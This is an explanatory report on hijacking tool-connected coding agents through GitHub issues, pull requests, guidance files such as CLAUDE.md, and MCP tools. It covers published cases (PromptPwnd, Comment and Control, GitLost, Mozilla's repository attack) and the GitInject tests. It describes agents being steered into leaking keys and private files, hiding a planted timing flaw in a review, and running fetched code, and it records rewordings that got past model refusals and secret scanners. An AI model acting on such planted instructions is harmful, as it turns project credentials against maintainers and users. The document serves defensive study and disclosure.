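# Security of tool-connected AI agents at runtime: hijacking through CI pipelines and agent tool protocols

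## How tool-connected agents work and where untrusted text enters

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so the text it produces causes actions such as running a command, editing a file or posting a comment. Software projects use agents for routine tasks on GitHub, a site that hosts code. People report bugs and request features by opening "issues", and they propose code changes as "pull requests", which a maintainer can accept or reject. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of agent on GitHub. Triage agents label and deduplicate new issues. Review agents comment on pull requests. CI agents run with a command shell inside a project's continuous-integration (CI) pipeline, which automatically builds, tests and releases its software. Coding agents write code changes.

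All four read text written by strangers, and they commonly hold one of the project's credentials. An attacker can therefore write instructions into an issue and wait for the project's agent to read them. If the agent follows them, the attacker has hijacked it and it uses the project's authority on the attacker's behalf. Greshake and colleagues described this technique in 2023 as indirect prompt injection. It is called "indirect" because the attacker plants text that the AI system will read in its normal work, and never has to talk to the system itself.

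### The agent loop

Suppose a maintainer sets up an agent to label each new issue in a project, for example as "bug" or "documentation". When somebody opens an issue, a program around the model sends it a text containing the maintainer's instructions, the issue's title and body, and a list of tools with a description of each. The model returns more text. If that text is formatted as a tool call, such as a search for older issues on the same subject, the program reads the tool's name and arguments, runs the search with its own credentials, appends the results to the original text and sends everything to the model again. The loop ends when the model returns an answer, here a list of labels, instead of another tool call.

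The model never accesses GitHub directly. It outputs proposed actions, which ordinary software can carry out or block.

The input also grows with every round. The search adds the text of older issues, each by a different author. An attacker can therefore reach the agent through any text that a tool can fetch, not only through the issue that the agent is labelling.

### One stream of tokens

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The maintainer's instructions and the stranger's bug report sit in the same sequence. Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models therefore cannot reliably judge how much weight an instruction deserves from where it came from. Willison, a programmer who has collected dozens of these attacks, coined the term "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an older attack on databases.

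Programs use SQL to query databases. If a website builds a query by pasting a visitor's input into a line of SQL, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL into the form and the database will run it. Parameterised queries completely prevent this. The program sends the query with a placeholder where the input belongs and supplies the input separately. The database parses the query without the input, so nothing in the input can become a command. This works because SQL has a grammar, which lets a parser distinguish instructions from values.

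No such parser exists for a prompt. The maintainer's request to choose a label and a different request in the issue text are both in English, and the model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the comparison with SQL injection is therefore dangerous, because it leads experienced web developers to expect an equally clean fix. Willison and David C agree about the mechanism but disagree about the name "prompt injection", which describes the fault well but misleads people about how fully it can be fixed.

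Developers can mark the boundary between instructions and data, for instance by wrapping the issue in tags and telling the model to treat the tagged text as data. David C counts this among the measures that make an attack harder. But the tags are more tokens in the same sequence, and whether the model follows the instruction depends on what it learned in training. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. He bases this on how current models work, and experiments are needed to measure how often injections succeed against a given model.

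Defences divide in the same way. A training-time defence changes the model's weights so that the model ignores injected instructions more often. A runtime defence works outside the weights while the agent runs. It can be a limit on permissions, a sandbox (a closed-off environment for running commands), a filter on inputs, or a person who has to approve each action. David C recommends putting more effort into deterministic safeguards, which don't depend on a language model's judgement, as some runtime defences do. He is wary of filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

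### GitHub Actions

On GitHub, the site's own automation service, GitHub Actions, usually starts the labelling agent. A maintainer writes a workflow, a file in the repository that lists steps and names the event that triggers them. The event can be a new issue, a comment, a pull request, a push of new code, a time of day or the end of another workflow. GitHub then runs the steps in order on a machine called a runner. Each step either runs a command or calls a reusable component, an "action", that somebody else may have written. Several AI companies publish actions that start their agents. *Continuous AI in practice*, from GitHub's research group, describes agents that can run on any of the ordinary triggers, including issues and comments.

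Each run gets a description of the event that started it, including the title and body of the issue or the text of the comment, exactly as the author typed them. A workflow can copy these fields into a command, a variable or a prompt. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simplified version of an issue labeller from the repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The workflow starts whenever anyone opens an issue. Its first job puts the title and body in the agent's prompt, next to the request to choose labels. A second job, which is a plain script, extracts the labels from the agent's answer and applies them.

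Wang and colleagues find two routes for an attacker in this design. In the first, "prompt-to-agent", the text of the issue can steer the agent and its use of any tools it has. In the second, "prompt-to-script", the text can shape the agent's answer, which the script in the second job then acts on. The second route stays open even if the agent has no tools. Neither route requires the attacker to write valid code, so checks built to catch injected code have little to detect.

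A run also receives credentials. GitHub issues it a token, GITHUB_TOKEN, which lets its steps read from or write to the repository within the permissions the workflow grants. Maintainers can add secrets, such as the key to a paid AI service or to a registry where the project publishes releases.

The access a workflow gets when it runs on a pull request depends on which trigger the maintainer picked. An outside contributor usually copies the repository (a fork), changes the code there and offers the result. Under the trigger `pull_request`, GitHub runs the workflow file from the merged version of the code, so the outsider may have rewritten the workflow itself. GitHub therefore gives such a run from a fork a read-only token and withholds the other secrets. This is safe but inconvenient, since a read-only token can't attach a label. The trigger `pull_request_target` avoids this limit. It takes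 the workflow from the project's own default branch, which the outsider cannot alter, so GitHub gives the job the project's token and access to its secrets. In its documentation, GitHub equates this with the trust it gives to a push by a collaborator, and lists labelling and triage among the uses.

The known danger of `pull_request_target` is that a workflow may fetch the outsider's code and run it with access to those secrets, a mistake security people call a "pwn request". In June 2026, GitHub changed its standard component for fetching code so that the new version blocks the common forms of this mistake by default (GitHub, 2026). That month, GitHub also stopped runs that outsiders can trigger from writing to the default branch's cache, a store of files that more trusted workflows later load (GitHub, *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026).

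Both changes deal with code, but an agent running under `pull_request_target` can read a pull request's title without fetching any code, because the title arrives with the event. The cache rule reduces what an attacker can reach after hijacking an agent, but it doesn't prevent the hijacking.

### The Model Context Protocol

GitHub Actions starts an agent and gives it credentials, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to give it tools. Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024 as an open standard, so that the maker of a database or an issue tracker could write one connector for every AI application. The main MCP software kits had close to half a billion downloads a month, according to a post on the protocol's July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

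The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has three kinds of participants (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The host is the AI application, such as a code editor with a built-in assistant. A server is a program that offers tools or data. The host creates a client for each server to handle the connection between them. A local server runs on the same machine as the host and exchanges messages with it directly. A remote server runs elsewhere, communicates over HTTP as a website does, and typically serves many clients. If the labelling agent used MCP, its host might connect to one server for GitHub issues and another for the project's documentation.

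Servers can offer tools, resources, and prompts. Tools are functions that the model can call, such as a search. Resources are data, such as the contents of a file. Prompts are templates for a request. An older version of the Model Context Protocol specification assigns prompts to the user, tools to the model, and resources to either.

Text from all three can reach the model, and tools supply text both before and after a call. Before any call, the host requests a list of tools from each server and merges the lists into one for the model. Each entry has a name, an input format and a description that explains when to use the tool. The model receives the full description, but the user may see only a short title. After a call, the result comes back as more text. This can include error messages, which Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends passing to the model so that it can correct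 its call and try again. The list of tools can also change after the user has connected the server.

A server can use one more channel, called sampling, to ask the host's model to complete a text. The project deprecated sampling in July 2026, but it will keep working for at least a year.

According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or look into other servers, and the host enforces this. But text from all the servers ends up in the model's input, so a sentence in a result from the documentation server can lead the model to propose a call to the GitHub server without either server breaking its isolation. The protocol lets the application decide how to manage the text it collects.

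The specification also says that a person "should" always be able to deny a tool call, which in a technical standard is a recommendation rather than a requirement. In a CI pipeline, there is often nobody to ask, since the labelling agent may run overnight. Apart from any flaws in the protocol or its software, which are a separate subject, connecting an agent to a server increases the number of people who can write text that the agent reads.

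### Who writes the text, and what the credentials permit

| Text the labelling agent may read | Who can write it |
|---|---|
| Instructions in the workflow file | People with write access to the repository |
| Title and body of an issue | Anyone with a GitHub account |
| Comments | Anyone with an account who can see the repository |
| Title, description and code of a pull request | Anyone who opens one |
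| README and other files on the default branch | Maintainers, and contributors whose changes they accepted |
| Description of an MCP tool | Whoever runs or publishes the server |
| Result of an MCP tool | Whoever runs the server, and whoever wrote the data it fetched |

Nakibly and Babo point out that who is at risk depends on the kind of text. Maintainers write the README and visitors' agents read it, so an attack placed there hits visitors. Strangers can write issues that the maintainers' own agents read, so an attack in an issue hits the maintainers. A maintainer who looks at the issue first may notice nothing, because GitHub doesn't display some parts of a text, such as HTML comments. Most agents receive the raw text, including the hidden parts.

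The damage a hijacked agent can do depends on the credentials it can reach. A repository token with the narrowest useful permission lets the agent label issues, and broader permissions let it post comments or change code. A key to an AI service lets its holder run models at the project's expense. A registry key is worse, because its holder can publish a release that the project's users will install. A token given to an MCP server carries whatever rights its owner attached to it, which for a developer may include access to private repositories unrelated to the task. An agent with a shell on the runner can often read the credentials that the workflow placed there.

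From here on, we assume the attacker that Wang and colleagues define for GitHub. This person can open issues, post comments and submit pull requests like any user, but cannot change workflow files, settings or protected branches, or access secrets directly. We also assume that GitHub, the runner, the AI company and the maintainers' accounts are not compromised. This attacker is weak by the usual standards of computer security, but can retry a failed attack by opening another issue, and the retry may work because models don't respond the same way every time. Someone who publishes a malicious MCP server has more ways to attack, since that person also writes the tool descriptions.

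### The confused deputy and the lethal trifecta

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. The labelling agent fits this description because it may be able to apply labels and read the project's keys, and it takes in text from strangers who can do neither. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check on whose behalf it is acting. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because that check depends on a distinction between instructions and data that they lack. He suggests planning as if the attacker could use the agent's tools directly.

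Willison's "lethal trifecta", from June 2025, describes three conditions that together expose an agent to data theft. The agent can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate externally. Removing any one of these prevents the theft. Willison blames MCP for making the combination easy, because it encourages users to mix tools from different sources, and a single tool may provide all three. An email tool, for example, can read private messages, receive mail from strangers and send replies.

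Even in an open-source project, where the code is public, the labelling agent has access to private data if its shell can read the keys on the runner. The issue it reads is untrusted content, and a public comment is enough outside communication for an attacker to obtain the keys. The trifecta covers only theft. An agent that can change code or publish a release can do serious harm without leaking anything, so passing Willison's test doesn't make an agent safe.

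David C also cites a stricter rule, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Taken literally, this forbids the labelling agent, because a stranger who opens an issue normally has no right to label it. A workable version keeps the repository token away from the agent. The agent returns its answer, a fixed script compares it with the project's list of permitted labels, and only the script can write to the repository. If the agent also has no shell with which to read the AI service's key, a planted instruction can at worst cause a wrong label.

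## Demonstrated hijackings of coding agents through issues, pull requests and repositories

In late 2025, Google used a workflow much like the labelling agent described above to sort new issues in the repository of Gemini CLI, its command-line coding agent. A Gemini model read each issue and could run a few shell commands on a runner that held Google's credentials. Aikido Security, which sells code-scanning software, showed on a copy of the repository that a stranger could make the agent publish credentials just by writing an issue.

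Researchers have since demonstrated similar hijackings of agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub, and one attack that takes over a developer's own machine. Researchers, vendors and commentators disagree about whether the fault lies in the agents or in the way customers set them up.

### PromptPwnd

*PromptPwnd* (Daelman, December 2025) described the attack on Google's workflow, which copied the title and body of each new issue into the agent's prompt. The workflow passed them through environment variables, a standard precaution that keeps a shell from running an outsider's text as code. This did not stop the attack, because the text still reached the model.

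The agent had access to a key for the Gemini service, an access token for Google Cloud and a repository token that could edit issues and pull requests. Google had limited its tools to printing text and to viewing, editing and commenting on issues. Even with only these tools, the agent followed the planted instructions and wrote the Gemini key and the repository token into the body of the issue, which any visitor can read in a public repository. No step checked the edit against the agent's task before it went through.

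Aikido ran the test on a private copy with test credentials, so no real Google key leaked. Google fixed the workflow within four days of Aikido's report, which is good evidence that the attack path was real.

The evidence for Aikido's wider claim is weaker. Daelman writes that the pattern affects at least five Fortune 500 companies, but he does not name them or explain how Aikido counted them. He also writes that only some workflows have a confirmed exploit path, and that some of those require a collaborator's permissions. "Affected" may therefore mean only that a company had a workflow that fit the pattern. The Decoder's *AI agents in GitHub and GitLab workflows create new enterprise security risks* attributes the figure to Aikido's tests, but the only test Daelman describes in full is the one on Google's workflow.

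Aikido also has a commercial reason to present the problem as common. Daelman's first suggestion to worried readers is to scan their repositories with Aikido's product, although the company also published free detection rules that work without it. Most of this literature comes from companies that sell protection against the attacks they publish. That doesn't invalidate a working attack, but claims about how many companies are at risk should be judged separately. A demonstration proves that an attack path exists in one configuration with the model used at the time, but it can't show how many projects share that configuration or how often an attacker would succeed.

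Daelman also examined Anthropic's Claude Code Action and OpenAI's Codex action, which by default refuse to run when the person who triggered them lacks write access to the repository. A maintainer can switch this check off. In Aikido's tests of Claude Code Action, doing so almost always made it possible to leak a privileged repository token, even when the workflow didn't paste the outsider's text into the prompt, because Claude fetched the text with its own tools. The attack works on Codex only if a maintainer also weakens a second safeguard.

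### Comment and Control

Four months later, *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) described attacks on three agents. Guan, a security researcher, found the first one alone and worked on the others with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. The name plays on "command and control", the channel through which attackers direct machines they have taken over. These attacks use GitHub as the channel, so the attacker needs no server. The attacker puts the instructions in an issue or pull request, and the stolen credentials come back in a comment or commit.

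Guan distinguishes this from earlier indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants text on a web page and waits for someone to ask an assistant about it. A GitHub workflow can start as soon as a stranger opens an issue, without the victim doing anything.

**Claude Code Security Review**, an Anthropic component that checks pull requests for security flaws, put the pull request's title directly into its prompt. It placed no limit on the agent's tools, and any command the agent ran inherited every credential in the job. An attacker who wrote instructions into the title could make the agent collect the Anthropic key and the repository token. The agent then reported them as a "security finding" in a comment on the pull request. A copy also appeared in the run's log, which few people read.

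Guan had reported this to Anthropic in October 2025, according to *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026). His first version only ran a harmless command. Anthropic asked whether the method could also steal credentials, and he showed that it could. In November, Anthropic paid him $100 and raised the vulnerability's severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 on CVSS, a standard scale that ends at 10.

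Anthropic blocked the one command that Guan had used and added a warning to its documentation that the component "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and that maintainers should use it only on pull requests they trust. This limits its value as a security reviewer, since the pull requests most in need of review come from strangers. Guan argues that blocking a single command achieves little, because others reach the same credentials. His argument is plausible, but it rests on the component's design, and he told SecurityWeek (*Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*) that he hadn't attempted a full attack on the repaired version.

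In this attack, an outsider's pull request can expose secrets only if the maintainer has made them available to it, for example through `pull_request_target`. Guan acknowledges this condition and says that such repositories exist, but does not estimate how many.

Google offers the **Gemini CLI Action** to any project that wants Gemini to work on its issues. The attacker used an issue's title and comments to make the agent post the project's Gemini key in a public comment. Google paid $1,337. According to Guan's later clarification to SecurityWeek, Google responded by adding warnings to the agent's standing instructions but didn't change its tools. This fix still relies on the model to ignore planted text, which it failed to do in this attack.

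**GitHub Copilot Agent** takes on an issue, writes the code and opens a pull request. It starts only when a person assigns the issue to it, so the attack needs a victim's help. The attacker writes a harmless request in the issue and hides further instructions in an HTML comment, which the agent reads but the person assigning the issue doesn't see.

GitHub had given Copilot runtime security layers beyond the model's own training and instructions, but they did not prevent the leak. Copilot opened a pull request that contained four credentials. GitHub first closed Guan's report as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce, then reopened it after he sent more evidence, and paid him $500 in March 2026. It called the exposure a "previously identified architectural limitation" and said it was looking for ways to restrict it. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* notes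 that GitHub's March security roadmap for Actions lists more narrowly scoped secrets and a firewall for outgoing traffic as planned measures.

SecurityWeek reports that all three companies confirmed the findings. Guan calls his work the first public demonstration of one injection pattern across several vendors, and he documents a complete leak for each of his three targets. Aikido had already named several vendors' agents in December, but Daelman documents a complete leak only for Gemini CLI.

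### A gap in Claude Code's sandbox

Guan's attack on Claude worked because the agent's shell had access to the job's credentials. Anthropic had a defence against this in its more general Claude Code Action. When a maintainer lets people without write access trigger the agent, the software automatically removes credentials from the environment of shell commands, and it can run those commands in a sandbox.

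In April 2026, researchers at Microsoft found that Anthropic's protection covered the shell but not the tool that reads files. That tool ran inside the agent's main process, which still held the Anthropic key, so an instruction planted in an issue could lead the agent to read the key. The agent could then send it to the attacker by fetching a web page or posting a comment, if the workflow allowed either. Workflow files in a public repository are also public, so an attacker can check which tools are available before writing the issue.

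In Microsoft's laboratory test, a credential leaked despite two further defences. The researchers worded their instructions so that the model did not refuse to reveal it and GitHub's secret scanner, which looks for text in the format of a known key, did not catch it. They reported the problem on 29 April, and on 5 May Anthropic released a version of Claude Code that refuses to read the sensitive files.

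Microsoft's team first let an AI model explore the running system for an hour, but it found nothing. The team found the attack after giving the model the software's code and directing its analysis. This suggests that attackers may miss such gaps for a while, though it is one team's experience with one piece of software.

Microsoft began the research after seeing injection attempts in public repositories. In one, someone opened an issue in a copy of an open-source documentation project and disguised instructions as a feature request. The project's agent could search and read files and open pull requests. It followed the instructions and proposed a change that, once merged, would have sent visitors' session tokens to the attacker. Microsoft believes the person was using the copy to test attacks.

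### GitLost

The attacks described so far stole keys. In July 2026, Levi's *GitLost* showed an agent leaking private files instead. Levi works at Noma Security, which sells security products for AI agents. His target was GitHub Agentic Workflows, which lets maintainers describe a task in plain language and have an agent carry it out in GitHub Actions.

On GitHub, a company usually keeps its public and private repositories under one organisation account. In a public repository, Noma set up a workflow that started whenever somebody was assigned to an issue. The workflow's agent read the issue's title and body and could reply with a comment. It also had read access to the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

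The researchers then opened an issue that looked like a routine request from a sales executive after a customer meeting. An automation assigned the issue, which started the agent. The agent fetched the README files from a public and a private repository and posted both in a public comment. According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), the researchers also used the issue to request a file from a third repository, which did not have one.

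According to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026), the model refused the request when the researchers made it separately, but complied after a small change of wording made it look like part of the existing task. Levi writes that his team tested variations repeatedly, as an attacker would.

Noma used its own repositories, so the leaked private file was its own. It published the issue and the record of the run, which lets others check what happened in more detail than most of these reports allow. Noma is imprecise in calling the attacker "unauthenticated", since opening an issue requires an ordinary GitHub account, and in calling the leak silent, since the agent posted the file publicly under the issue.

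Levi, quoted in *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, attributes the flaw to the agent having permissions across the whole organisation while taking input from a public page. Levi notes that public comments completed the lethal trifecta by giving the data a way out. Nothing in the workflow compared where a piece of text came from with who would be able to read the reply.

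GitHub knew that Noma would publish but didn't answer questions from The Register, a technology news site. The Next Web's *GitLost* reported in July that Noma had proposed a documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories, and that GitHub had not added it. GitHub later updated its documentation, according to Forkast and to Kiteworks' *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word*. Kiteworks adds that Noma considers the design flaw still open.

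### A harmless-looking repository on a developer's machine

In all these cases, the maintainers' agent read a stranger's text. In an attack that Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network (0DIN) demonstrated on 25 June 2026, a developer instead downloads a stranger's repository and asks a coding agent to set it up. The date comes from eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk*.

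Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* describes an attack in which the attacker controls a repository, including its README and a Python package that it tells users to install. Claude Code follows the ordinary setup instructions. The package is designed to fail on first use, and its error message recommends another setup step. That step downloads the attacker's code from outside the repository and runs it, so a review of the repository would find nothing malicious.

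The attack opens a connection that lets the attacker run commands on the developer's machine with the developer's own permissions, which are broader than a typical CI agent's. The machine may hold passwords, keys and local files from many projects. Once the connection is open, the attacker no longer needs the agent.

The agent judged each command by its wording without checking what the command would fetch and run. 0DIN recommends that agents show users what a command will actually execute. Help Net Security mentions no fix from Anthropic.

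This is a borderline case of indirect prompt injection, because the README contained nothing that a person would recognise as an attack on an AI system, and a developer who followed the same steps by hand would also have been compromised. The agent adds to the risk because it treats a failed installation as a problem to solve and carries on, where a person might have become suspicious and stopped. 0DIN's attack didn't need configuration-file injection, which places instructions in repository files that an agent automatically loads as trusted guidance.

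### Product flaw or user's configuration

Noma called GitLost a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product. Expert Insights put "misconfigured" in its headline and described a workflow with excessive permissions and a guardrail that a prompt could bypass. Wing Security's *GitLost Isn't a Bug but It Is Your Problem* goes further, arguing that the attacker exploited no software vulnerability because the agent used only permissions it already had.

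GitHub's documentation supports the second reading. According to its guide to tokens, the token that a workflow receives automatically cannot reach other repositories. To read them, the agent needs a personal access token, which a user has to create and add to the workflow. GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions* likewise says that these agents cannot read other repositories "by default". So the GitLost attack can work only if somebody at the organisation has widened the agent's access.

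GitHub documents access to several repositories as a normal use of the product. A company that follows the instructions hasn't obviously made a mistake, and it may not realise that a public issue can now steer an agent with access to its private code. The company was also relying on the guardrail that failed after a rewording.

The other cases divide differently, as a comparison of what the user did with what the software lacked makes clear.

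| Target | What the user had to do | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI's own repository | Google's staff gave a triage agent credentials it didn't need for sorting | A check on what the agent wrote |
| Claude Code Security Review | Give secrets to runs on outsiders' pull requests | A limit on the agent's tools |
| Gemini CLI Action | Let it read strangers' issues | Separation between the key and the agent that posts comments |
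| Copilot Agent | Assign an issue to it | Separation between the credentials and the agent; a view of the hidden text |
| Claude Code Action (Microsoft's test) | Let people without write access trigger it | A sandbox that covered every tool |
| Agentic Workflows (GitLost) | Add a token for private repositories and allow public comments | A check on whether the reply contained private material |
| Claude Code on a developer's machine | Ask it to set up an unfamiliar repository | A check on what a command would download and run |

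The Copilot case is the hardest to blame on users. The victim changed no setting and used the product for its main purpose, and GitHub attributed the leak to its architecture. Microsoft's finding also suggests a fault in the product. The maintainer in that test had switched off a default check, a step Aikido considers extremely dangerous, but the protection Anthropic had built for that situation was incomplete.

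The Claude Code Security Review attack depended on choices by both the maintainer and Anthropic. A maintainer had to override GitHub's default and expose secrets to outsiders' pull requests, but Anthropic decided to give a reviewing agent unrestricted tools. Google wrote the agent in the first row and still configured it dangerously in its own repository, which weakens any argument that careful users would be safe.

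These failures are often misconfigurations, but that doesn't settle who is best placed to prevent them. A vendor can change a default once for all its customers, whereas each maintainer has to understand how a trigger, a token and a list of tools interact. GitHub made Agentic Workflows generally available on its Free, Team and Enterprise plans on 28 October 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*). The agent has read-only access by default, and separate jobs do the writing. These protections don't extend to custom jobs or to workflows that give the agent write access directly (InfoQ, 2026, *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls*), so security still depends heavily on each project's configuration. Read-only access wouldn't by itself have stopped GitLost, because the agent only needed to read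 a private file and post a reply that the workflow allowed.

### CVEs and security advisories

Software companies usually announce a vulnerability in an advisory and give it a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue that security tools use to warn people running an affected version. Lyons reported that Anthropic, Google and GitHub did neither after paying for Guan's findings. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* makes the same criticism. Forkast reports that GitHub issued no CVE, advisory or public statement for GitLost.

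Guan objects because many workflows name a fixed version of each component and keep using it until somebody edits the file. He told Lyons he knew of users still on a vulnerable version. Without an advisory, he said, they "may never know they are vulnerable – or under attack".

None of the three companies answered Lyons's questions, so the only reasons available are those they gave Guan. Anthropic said its component wasn't designed to withstand prompt injection, and GitHub said it already knew about the limitation. In these replies, both companies treated the weakness as a known property of the product that needed only a warning in the documentation.

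This reasoning has some merit. A CVE entry works best when a flaw in one version is fixed in the next. A new version can't fix a token to which a customer has given overly broad permissions, and users of Claude Code Security Review who upgraded because of a CVE entry could be falsely confident if Guan is right that other commands still work. But Anthropic did change its software in response to Guan, and people on the old version are worse off than people on the new one. Microsoft's finding fits the usual CVE format even better, because Anthropic fixed that flaw in a numbered release.

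An advisory can also recommend measures short of a complete fix, such as removing a tool, narrowing a token's permissions or requiring approval before an outsider's pull request starts a run. Anthropic's documentation already recommends requiring approval, but a maintainer who installed the component before November 2025 has little reason to go back and read it.

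## Live tests of prompt injection in CI pipelines

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly ran a set of attacks in real GitHub workflows and against several models, so its results are easier to compare than those of the separate demonstrations by Aikido, Guan and Noma.

The researchers wrote GitInject to run these tests. For each run, it creates a new public repository, adds a workflow, some code and the necessary secrets, and opens a pull request or an issue containing the attack. GitHub then starts the workflow on an ordinary runner. When the run ends, GitInject checks what happened and deletes the repository. The researchers owned all the repositories and keys, so the tests put nobody else's project at risk.

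The tests covered five workflows from four providers. Two use Anthropic's Claude Code Action, one to review pull requests and the other to sort issues. The other three use one agent each: OpenAI's Codex action, Google's Gemini CLI Action, and Cline, a coding agent that ran on OpenAI's models in these tests. All five workflows came from the vendors' published examples, with one change to the trigger of the Gemini workflow. The agent starts without a maintainer's approval in every workflow.

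These agents are widely used. In September 2026, Isbarov and colleagues searched code on GitHub and found about 30,300 workflow files that refer to Claude Code Action, 2,200 to the Codex action and 1,600 to the Gemini one. Some of those workflows may run only for trusted people, so the counts don't show how many are exposed to attack.

The eleven attacks aimed to steal credentials, make a reviewing agent overlook a flaw, list the owner's private repositories, or run up the owner's AI bill. The researchers ran each attack five times against each model they tried it on. Of the 23 combinations of attack and workflow, 15 worked against at least one model. Credential theft worked in five of ten combinations, review manipulation in five of six, listing private repositories in one of three, and inflating the bill in all four. Every provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one attack that the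 researchers rate as high severity.

### Configuration-file injection

Six of the eleven attacks use a file that the agent's own software treats as guidance from the project. Claude Code looks for a file called CLAUDE.md, Codex for AGENTS.md and Gemini CLI for GEMINI.md. Maintainers use these files to explain how to build the project or which coding style to follow, and the software gives them more authority than the description of a pull request. Configuration-file injection exploits this in four steps:

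1. The attacker copies the repository, adds a guidance file with instructions for the agent, and opens a pull request. No maintainer has to accept it.
2. The pull request starts the review workflow. GitHub's checkout component copies the project onto the runner as it would look after a merge, including the attacker's file.
3. The agent's software finds the file in the workspace and loads it as the operator's guidance, before the agent looks at the pull request.
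4. The model follows the file while it reviews the attacker's contribution.

The software doesn't check whether the file came from the project's own branch or from the unmerged contribution. The model can't check this itself, because the software presents the attacker's file exactly as it would present the owner's.

In three of the six attacks, the file contained instructions to find a credential and include it in the agent's review. By default, the checkout component stores the repository token on the runner for later steps to use. An agent that can read files or run commands may find it there. In the Gemini workflow, the researchers also targeted the key to Google's AI service. Gemini CLI removes this key from the environment of the commands it runs, but the key remains in the main process, where the agent recovered it. Microsoft found a similar gap in Claude Code Action.

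The other three attacks did not try to steal credentials. The attacker's pull request added a security module with a subtle flaw. Comparing a guess with a secret token took slightly longer the more of the guess was correct, so an attacker could work out the token by timing the replies. The guidance file assigned responsibility for such comparisons to another team. Claude, the reviewer, then described the comparison as properly handled and commented only on other matters. Without the file, Claude reported the flaw.

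Isbarov and colleagues argue that an attacker can steal the repository token and manipulate reviews even under `pull_request`, the safer of GitHub's two triggers. Only theft of the Gemini key requires `pull_request_target`, so they switched that workflow to it. But Claude and Codex need a key to run and write access to post a review, and a `pull_request` run from a fork gets neither by default. The researchers don't explain how the agents got them in these tests, so the results apply most clearly to projects that give runs on outsiders' pull requests more access than the default. Guan's attack on Claude also required such access.

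### The same attack in a pull request and in a guidance file

The researchers also put the instructions in the body of the pull request, to separate the effect of the file from the effect of the instructions. The table shows how many attacks worked by each route, excluding the attack on the owner's bill and the tests of Cline. Fewer attacks apply to OpenAI's models because the Codex workflow doesn't handle issues.

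| Model | Worked from pull request or issue text | Worked from a guidance file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

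Six of the nine models refused every attack in the text of a pull request or issue, but four of those six followed both guidance-file attacks. Seven models followed at least one guidance-file attack. In their fourteen paired comparisons with pull-request attacks, only the guidance-file attack worked in ten, and both worked in four.

The tests involving the Gemini key give the cleanest comparison between injection locations. On each of the three Gemini models, the same instruction failed in all five runs when it was in the pull request and succeeded in all five when it was in GEMINI.md. The comparisons for manipulated reviews are less exact because the cover story changed along with the location. The pull-request version posed as a notice from an internal audit, while the file version claimed to limit the scope of the review.

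Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in the test, resisted both attacks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Google model tested, followed the guidance file in both. So the agent's software determines whether a stranger's file is treated as guidance, but the model also affects whether the attack succeeds. Isbarov and colleagues don't claim a trend towards safer models, because they tried only two such attacks on each model and can't tell whether the resistance comes from capability, training or the vendor's standing instructions.

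Opus 4.7 did comply with the attack meant to run up the owner's bill. The researchers filled a pull request up to GitHub's size limit and got the agent to write as long an answer as its settings allowed. Each run cost the owner $1.11, compared with $0.32 when the agent refused. Extrapolating from these figures, a hundred such pull requests would cost between $32 and $111. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also complied. The attack is only a request for a lot of work, so a model trained to spot suspicious instructions has little to detect.

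### Five runs per test

On GitHub, every attack either succeeded in all five runs against a given model or failed in all five, but five runs leave the true success rates uncertain. Isbarov and colleagues calculate 95% Wilson intervals, a standard estimate of the range of true rates that fit a small sample. For zero successes in n runs, the upper limit is z² / (n + z²), where z is 1.96. With five runs, this gives 3.84 / 8.84, or 43.4%. By the same method, five successes in five runs fit a true rate as low as 56.6%.

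An attack that works one time in ten has a 59% chance of failing five times in a row. An attacker who opened ten pull requests would still have about a 65% chance of at least one success, if the attempts were independent. The researchers would have needed 73 runs without a success to bring the upper limit on the success rate below 5%.

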